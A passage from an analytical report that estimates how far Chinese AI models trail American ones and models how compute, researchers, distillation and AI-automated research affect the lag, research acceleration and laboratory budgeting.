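where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from all the scores at once, then looks for the date when American models had the same capability.

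V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics contest problems, so that test showed little about which was better. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, so I trust its figure more than DeepSeek's, though CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

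*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found a similar spread for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the time, the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which suited Kimi K3. The Epoch index takes more account of how hard each benchmark is, and Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on difficult mathematics.

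In cybersecurity tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capability comparable to GPT-5.2's, according to a summary by Tabbit (2026), which puts it about six months behind.

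Some estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, so this comparison is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for comparing the two countries. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

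These are all backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag if the leader is speeding up. scaling01 projected from recent trends that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its April 2026 launch.

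| Chinese model and measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice of tests (CAISI) | 2 |
| Best open-weight model, Epoch index (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity (UK AISI) | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's choice of tests (CAISI) | 8 |
| Projected time to match Mythos Preview (scaling01) | 9–11 |

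*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, but it does not measure their current lag. For general capability in mid-2026, four to eight months seems the most reasonable range.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. But by early December, after a change in the Artificial Analysis index and new American releases, the best Chinese model was 28% behind on that index. Percentages like these don't convert into months, and they vary by test. DeepSeek V4 scored 6% below GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions and 44% below it on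 the software translation test.

Measuring the lag by release dates also leaves out models that companies have but haven't released. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### Putting both countries into one formula

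With $K$ for compute, $L$ for researchers and $\alpha$ for compute's elasticity, the Cobb-Douglas function gives a rough idea of China's research output relative to America's:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{China}}}{Y_{\text{US}}} = \left(\frac{K_{\text{China}}}{K_{\text{US}}}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{L_{\text{China}}}{L_{\text{US}}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Azhar and Petrovic (2026) put China's compute at one-eighth of the American level in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* ("Chinese AI May Be Replaying Toyota's Upset of Detroit"), an account of a visit to 14 Chinese AI organisations. With 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States and a compute elasticity of 0.2, China's output is $0.125^{0.2} \times 1.2^{0.8}$, or 0.76 of the American total.

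The table shows the ratio for three counts of researchers. The middle elasticity is Ho and Whitfill's figure for frontier laboratories, and the elasticity of 0.2 is Douglas and Verstyuk's.

| Chinese researchers per American one | α = 0.2 | α = 0.67 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Dongbi) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 (NeurIPS authors) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 3.6 (Digital Science) | 1.86 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

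If compute's elasticity is 0.2, which country produces more depends on how researchers are counted. If it is 0.8, China produces at most a quarter of the American output on any count. So the definition of an AI researcher matters much less if compute is important. On the NeurIPS count, China would be ahead only if compute's elasticity were below about 0.08. Even if China had 3.6 times as many researchers as the United States, it would be ahead only if the elasticity were below 0.38.

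For frontier laboratories, uncertainty about chips matters at least as much as uncertainty about researchers. With a compute elasticity of 0.67 and 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States, China produces 18% of American output if the American lead in compute is 14 to 1, and 36% if it is 5 to 1.

The formula also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. With equal weights on researchers and compute, going from 1.2 to 3.6 Chinese researchers per American researcher raises China's relative output from 0.39 to 0.67 if σ is 1, but only from 0.30 to 0.38 if σ is 0.7.

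### From research output to a lag in months

An output of 0.27 means that China does 27% as much new research as the United States in a given period. It doesn't mean that Chinese models are 27% as good, or 73% of a year behind. The lag also depends on how much training compute each country has and how much it learns from the other.

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that the follower has $1/G$ as much as the leader. Then

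$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

At Epoch AI's rates, $g$ is about 50. If every useful method were public, China would be behind only in training compute, and an eightfold gap would put it 6 months behind. If the countries were completely isolated, and Chinese methods were 27% as efficient as American ones, $G$ would be about 30 and the lag would be 10 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year instead of tenfold, the lags become 9 and 15 months.

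The same research output is therefore consistent with quite different lags. The measured lag of four to eight months better fits the case where methods are public. This suggests that Chinese companies get many of their methods from elsewhere, use their chips unusually well, or both.

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China's training compute is about two years behind that of the United States, at the American level of mid-2023, while its models are only six to eight months behind. They favour the explanation that Chinese laboratories use their chips unusually well, and calculate that these laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

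But Chinese companies would be two years behind only if they also used methods from two years ago. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-year delay is a 25-fold gap in compute. With up-to-date methods, that gap would put them about 10 months behind at Epoch AI's rates. A seven-month lag would then mean that Chinese companies were about 2.5 times as efficient as American ones. If efficiency instead improves threefold a year, they would be about five times as efficient, which is within Azhar and Petrovic's range. Chinese companies may well be more efficient, but their advantage could be much smaller than Azhar and Petrovic suggest.

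### Distillation, published research and following

Some of that apparent efficiency could come from American compute, because a Chinese company that distils an American model benefits from chips that don't appear in any count of Chinese compute.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on their output on a large scale since 2024 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave a different explanation. He said that having less compute led Chinese laboratories to find ways to calculate attention with much less of it. Both explanations could be true.

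Kimi K3's uneven results are weak evidence for distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity, although it was close to them on many popular benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason, since a model trained on another model's answers may not learn much about subjects those answers rarely cover. But training hard for popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

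Progress rates don't settle the question either. From about autumn 2025, the fastest Chinese laboratories improved more quickly on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 also mentions luck, training aimed at the tests, and the comparison's use of only the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

As a rough estimate using Epoch AI's rates, if distillation tripled a company's effective compute, it would cut the lag by a little over three months, so a measured lag of six months would have been about nine without it. If distillation increased effective compute by only 50%, it would cut the lag by just over a month.

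Published research has a similar effect, but it is legal and works in both directions. Azhar and Petrovic report that DeepSeek's method for compressing attention memory spread across the industry within a year, and that several laboratories adopt only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20%. American companies can read the same papers but publish less about their own frontier models, so Chinese research probably helps them more directly than their recent research helps Chinese companies.

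Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows that something is possible and often has a good idea of how the leader did it. If a leader tests 20 ideas to find one that works, a follower who knows which one worked needs to test only that one. A shortage of experiment compute therefore hurts a country less if it is following than if it is trying to lead.

The unbroken run of American frontier models from 2023 to 2025 fits this. If there had been ten such models, each equally likely to come from either country, the chance of all ten being American would be about one in a thousand. Chinese models have led in narrower areas, though. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, and Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages.

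The trend is harder to reconcile with the view that compute determines how fast AI progresses. According to Epoch AI, China's share of the world's compute has fallen, yet its lag in capabilities seems to have shrunk until at least mid-2026. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026) remarks that American companies have a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". Distillation, smuggling and rented chips could explain some of this. Changes in compute may also take time to affect capabilities, since models released in 2026 depended partly on chips and research from earlier years.

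### What Chinese developers say is holding them back

The people who run Chinese laboratories mostly complain about chips. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute. He said they could spend heavily on next-generation research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Azhar and Petrovic report that more than half of China's compute goes to running models for users. If American companies keep a larger share for research, the gap in research compute is wider than 8 to 1.

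Speakers at the conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thought the gap might even be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. CAISI notes that Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month, so Tang had an incentive to sound confident.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been a problem for the company but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a 2023 interview quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he said that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had wanted as much computing power as possible to run larger experiments. High-Flyer went from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, well before the main export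 controls.

Money limits other Chinese companies more than it limits DeepSeek. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies would probably still be somewhat short of compute even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

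Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking but said it also lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". His complaint is about what researchers choose to work on, which can't be measured by counting researchers or chips. Tang similarly hoped that younger researchers would face less pressure to deliver products.

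In eWeek's account, nobody complained of having too few researchers. This evidence is useful because the speakers decide what their companies buy and whom they hire. It isn't decisive, since developers who want more chips have reason to stress the shortage, and they spoke before that summer's strong Chinese releases. It fits CSET's finding that the heaviest users of compute worry most about getting enough of it.

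### Dozens of companies sharing scarce chips

Gul sees the dozens of Chinese companies training their own models as insurance against any one company's failure, though dividing scarce chips among them may seem wasteful. Gul adds that good models can come from unexpected places. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

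Traffic on OpenRouter depends heavily on price, so high traffic doesn't show that a model is close to the frontier. Gul's point about surprise is also more about how hard it is for outsiders to predict Chinese releases than about how good the models are. The argument about failure is better, because if one of the three leading American developers fell behind, the United States would lose a third of its frontier.

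The drawback is that each Chinese company has less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba each trained a major 2025 model with between 4.0 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5 is about 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it calls speculative. By these estimates, the four Chinese models together used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-5.

If the four companies had pooled their compute to train one model, it would have had four times as much training compute, which is worth about four months at Epoch AI's rates. But China would have had one attempt instead of four. The best of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the four companies would therefore make up for having a quarter of the compute only if a company one standard deviation above average got about 3.8 times as much out of its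 chips as an average company.

Differences that large seem unlikely among companies that read each other's papers and quickly adopt the same methods. On this rough calculation, dividing the compute slows China in a race to train the strongest single model. But the calculation leaves out the competitive pressure on each company and the methods that four teams can discover and share. Chinese companies also couldn't simply combine their chips, which are in different places and come from different makers. Meituan's all-Chinese cluster, for example, may add compute that a company built around Nvidia's software would struggle to use.

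Having many AI companies probably helps a country find ways to save compute, specialise and catch up, but it helps less with taking the lead, which may require very large training runs. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

### Other countries, and companies in the same country

Other countries provide a rough check. Britain has excellent researchers and little compute of its own, but Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI classes as both American and British, makes some of the world's best models with Google's chips. France's Mistral has mostly lacked that kind of support. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, slightly below OpenAI's o1-mini from eight months earlier. A DeepSeek model also released in May 2025 scored 141.8. This suggests that good researchers need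 access to a lot of compute, but scaling01 explains Europe's position differently, arguing that it has the money and talent but hasn't seriously tried to compete.

The Gulf states are closer to the reverse case. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), they are offering energy and capital to attract developers, so they evidently don't expect data centres alone to produce leading models. None of them has yet produced a model that Epoch AI classifies as frontier.

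Companies in the same country make a better test because they can hire from the same pool of people. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. An Alibaba model released two weeks after Grok 4 scored 145.3 with about one-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be enormously wrong for compute to be the main difference between the Alibaba model and Grok 4.

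Google is a less clear-cut case. It owns more AI compute than any other company, but in July 2026 scaling01 found that Google's models were behind those of the best Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index. However, Google also needs chips for its own products and rents many to other companies, including Anthropic, whose models were ahead of both Google's and the Chinese laboratories'.

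## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Until recently, a country could have plenty of chips but too few researchers, or the reverse. AI agents now write code, run experiments and propose ideas, so a laboratory can get more research labour by running more chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign of how fast this is happening. If AI can do enough of the work, the number of human researchers will matter much less.

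### Buying researchers with chips

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour in effective researchers:

$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

Here $K$ is only the inference compute a laboratory uses for research, $C$ is the capability of its model, and $\gamma$ determines how much a better model makes up for having fewer copies. $C$ is scaled so that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies $C$ by $e$, about 2.7, and therefore $N$ by $e^{\gamma}$. Existing estimates imply that $\gamma$ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a gain of one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, is worth 16% to 35% more inference compute.

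Suppose a laboratory replaces 1,000 copies of a model with 1,000 copies of a newer one that scores five points higher and costs the same to run. The new copies do the work of 2,100 to 4,500 old ones. Frontier models have recently gained 14 points a year, so a five-point gain takes about four months, which is less time than any country would need to double its human research workforce.

Countries with more compute can run more copies of their models, and those models are usually better. A country with a fifth of its rival's inference compute, and models six months behind, would have only 2% to 7% as many effective researchers. This assumes that both countries devote the same share of their inference compute to research and that neither can use the other's models. The range for $\gamma$ is rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

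### Tasks that only people can do

The formula treats enough weak copies as equal to one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Its own model divides research into tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only a share $\alpha$. The tasks are complements, so even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

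$$\bar{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers. In this formula $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task replaces another, and the paper's baseline is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output can reach at most 5.9 times what they could produce alone.

The table shows the output the model predicts for different amounts of AI labour. Labour is given as a multiple of the human workforce, and output as a multiple of what people could produce alone.

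| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 workforces | AI labour worth 100 workforces | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 23 | 35 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 366 |

Ten times as much AI labour adds little when AI can do only half the tasks, because the work still has to wait for people to finish the rest, but it raises output sixfold when AI can do 90% of them. Making AI capable of more tasks also has limited effect if the amount of AI labour stays fixed. If that labour is equivalent to ten human workforces, output can't exceed 11 times what people would produce alone, because the same AI copies have to cover every task AI can do.

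The paper uses the "time horizon" of AI models to estimate how quickly the human-only share is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, each doubling automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The baseline estimate of that fraction is 60%, so a human-only share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. At the low end of the paper's range, each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work.

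These figures come from 96 test tasks, which may not resemble a researcher's working week. They also measure a task's difficulty by its length. A senior researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which experiment should get 1,000 chips, yet that decision could be harder for AI than a week of programming. But AI is improving at such decisions too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

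### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Epoch AI compares these effects using the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, where $\lambda$ is the duplication parameter and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. In that case, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the extra effort more than offsets the growing difficulty, and slows if $r$ is below 1.

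Epoch AI's best data, from computer chess, gave an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but none was statistically significant. Each relied on a single average growth rate for software and a count of published authors. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI's median was only about 0.25. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill: 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

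If $r$ were slightly below 1, progress would slow gradually. With the chess estimates, where $\lambda$ is about 0.39, a tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the growth rate by only 17%. With the same $\lambda$ and an $r$ of 1.89, the same gain would raise it by about half.

The same paper doesn't assume that AI can do every task, so it sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI must become cheaper to run fast enough, and the share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. Each condition has a corresponding return, and both returns must exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for the cost of running AI (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the human-only share (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though the paper warns against reading this as a probability. The cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

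The return of 1.07 is probably too high if experiments matter, because the paper measures past research effort by staff alone, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which include research compute with an elasticity of two-thirds, imply that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That would lower the return to 0.8. If experiment compute also stayed fixed, AI labour would raise research output with an elasticity of only a third, and the return would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

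That stricter condition wouldn't apply if better methods reduced the compute needed for each useful experiment at the same rate, because a fixed supply of chips could then run more and more experiments. The result again depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models, the same assumption that led Whitfill and Wu to different estimates of how easily researchers replace compute.

In a different test, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if $r$ is 1, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since the launch of its coding agent when its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too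 high. But if $r$ is 1.89, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the same reports would put Anthropic just above it.

Their formula for effective researchers gives another check. For a laboratory that minimises costs, one extra point raises research effort by $\gamma$ times AI inference's share of research spending. If $r$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, inference would have to take more than half of the research budget to meet the threshold. If $\gamma$ is 0.15, spending the whole budget on inference would fall just short.

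### A million copies of the same researcher

All these calculations assume that AI labour is as varied as human labour. Parallel search works best when researchers try different approaches, but copies of one model have the same training and parameters, so they may well try the same approaches to a given problem.

Most of a very large AI workforce would be wasted if its members took very similar approaches. Suppose a million copies of an AI system each propose one idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution. If the correlation in quality between any two ideas is 0.5, the expected best is about as good as the best of 2,000 independent ideas. If the correlation is 0.8, it is about as good as the best of 40.

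Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, but those ratings of individual ideas don't measure how much a thousand of them would overlap. The results from the AIRA_2 agents are more relevant. When the agents didn't share their attempts, their progress levelled off, as one would expect if they kept trying similar things.

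Copies also have advantages over people. They can read one another's results almost immediately, and they don't need credit for their ideas. They can also run many quick trials at once, as the ten specialist agents did. AI workforces may therefore be very good at testing many variations on a known method and less good at finding an unusual method. If the same model also chooses which ideas to test, it may reject the same good idea every time.

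A laboratory can reduce the overlap by giving copies different instructions or evidence, or by using models from several developers.

Duplication also affects whether progress can accelerate. The published values of $r$ come mostly from research done by humans. If $\lambda$ were half as large for AI copies, the estimate of $r$ for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95.

### What METR found at Anthropic

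METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

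The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

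METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026)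 notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore can't check whether experiment compute is holding the company back.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

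Reasoning models may also explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline period includes both reasoning and non-reasoning models. At Epoch AI's rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, the baseline would average about 11.5 points a year. A rate 1.9 times as fast would then be about 1.6 times the pace of reasoning models alone, which would still be a large acceleration.

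Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli, who also wrote *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

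$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. One could still credit AI with the rest if the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made compute more useful, but AI labour would not have had the same effect without that compute.

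At Epoch AI's rates, better methods account for about 59% of progress. If training compute grew no faster than before, a 1.9-fold speed-up in overall progress means that methods were improving about 2.5 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, that faster improvement would take roughly 5.4 times as much research labour if research compute kept growing as before, but roughly 2.5 times as much if research compute rose in proportion to labour.

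### Smaller studies of AI's contribution

Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, and the study measures the gain from a more capable model, which is what Cunningham and colleagues most want to know. But it was a pilot with one task, and speed is much easier to measure than the value of a new research direction.

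Most other estimates rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and their answers implied that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's fourfold figure is much higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

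Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That estimate assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In Tadepalli's model, even a true fourfold gain in labour would only about double software progress if research compute stayed the same.

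### Which countries would gain?

The argument that compute-rich countries will pull ahead depends on gains compounding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in capability and power. The leading laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably lies outside them. Their growth may slow within a few years as they use up this outside supply.

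A country with as many human researchers as its rival but a fifth of the compute produces about 34% as much research, assuming a compute elasticity of two-thirds. If AI did all the research, the country would also have a fifth of its rival's research labour, and its output would fall to 20% of its rival's. If its models were also six months behind, its output would fall to between 10% and 14%.

Others expect AI labour to run into limits, most obviously the compute available for experiments. This would slow everyone's progress, but it wouldn't help the country with fewer chips, since experiments need chips too. If AI labour became abundant everywhere and only experiments limited research, a country with a fifth of the compute would still produce about a fifth as much research.

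Progress could also stall because AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even perfecting that stage could at most double the run's efficiency. Further gains would depend on ideas for the other stage, which might still have to come from people.

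A lasting need for human judgement is the best reason to think that a large research workforce will still matter. In the task model, a country with 20% more researchers has a 20% higher ceiling on research output if its AI can do the same tasks. But a country whose models are six months behind can automate less. If AI could do 90% of research tasks in the leading country, the paper's baseline figures imply that it could do only about 65% in the country behind. With AI labour worth 100 human workforces in each, AI would multiply research output by 68 in the leading country and 12 in the other. Under the paper's slowest estimate of how quickly human-only work shrinks, those multipliers would be 68 and 42. Under either estimate, weaker models reduce research output by far more than 20% more researchers could make up, unless those researchers can use the leading country's models.

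## What does each answer imply for scaling and for national policy?

A laboratory with more money has to decide how much to spend on chips and how much on people. A government that wants to lead can restrict a rival's chips or try to attract researchers. One that wants to slow everyone down for safety reasons has to decide what to limit. The best choice in each case depends largely on compute's output elasticity.

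### How a laboratory should divide its budget

A laboratory gets the most from a fixed research budget when the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise it could do better by moving money from one to the other. In the Cobb-Douglas function, with $\alpha$ as compute's elasticity, the two are equal when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\text{compute spending}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\text{staff spending}}$$

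so the laboratory should spend a share $\alpha$ of its research budget on compute.

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. One researcher then costs as much as 57 chips. A laboratory that splits $6 billion equally between researchers and chips has 3,000 researchers and 171,000 chips. If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, another researcher raises output by about 0.011%, and another 57 chips raise it by 0.022%. The laboratory should therefore shift money from researchers to chips until it has 2,000 researchers and 228,000 chips, which raises output by 6%. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, it should instead move to 4,800 researchers and 68,000 chips, which raises output by 21%.

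Misjudging $\alpha$ slightly has little effect on a laboratory's research output, but a laboratory that budgeted as if $\alpha$ were 0.2 when it was two-thirds would get 40% less research than it could have.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
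| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Research compute as a share of research compute plus staff | 59% | 75% | 72% |

Anthropic's 59% compute share matches the share implied by OpenAI's reported spending in 2024. It is probably a little low, because the staff figure includes people who don't do research. The two Chinese companies spend relatively more on compute, even though Chinese researchers are cheaper. We would expect this if researchers and compute are complements, but three companies with very different businesses are weak evidence.

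From July to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), compared with $6.8 billion for compute in all of 2025. To keep the same share of total spending, payroll would have to be running at about $17 billion a year, so compute's share has probably risen.

According to Epoch AI, final training runs take only a small share of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, as they do at OpenAI. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Spending so little on final runs makes sense if methods matter, since a final run produces one model while a better method improves every later model too.

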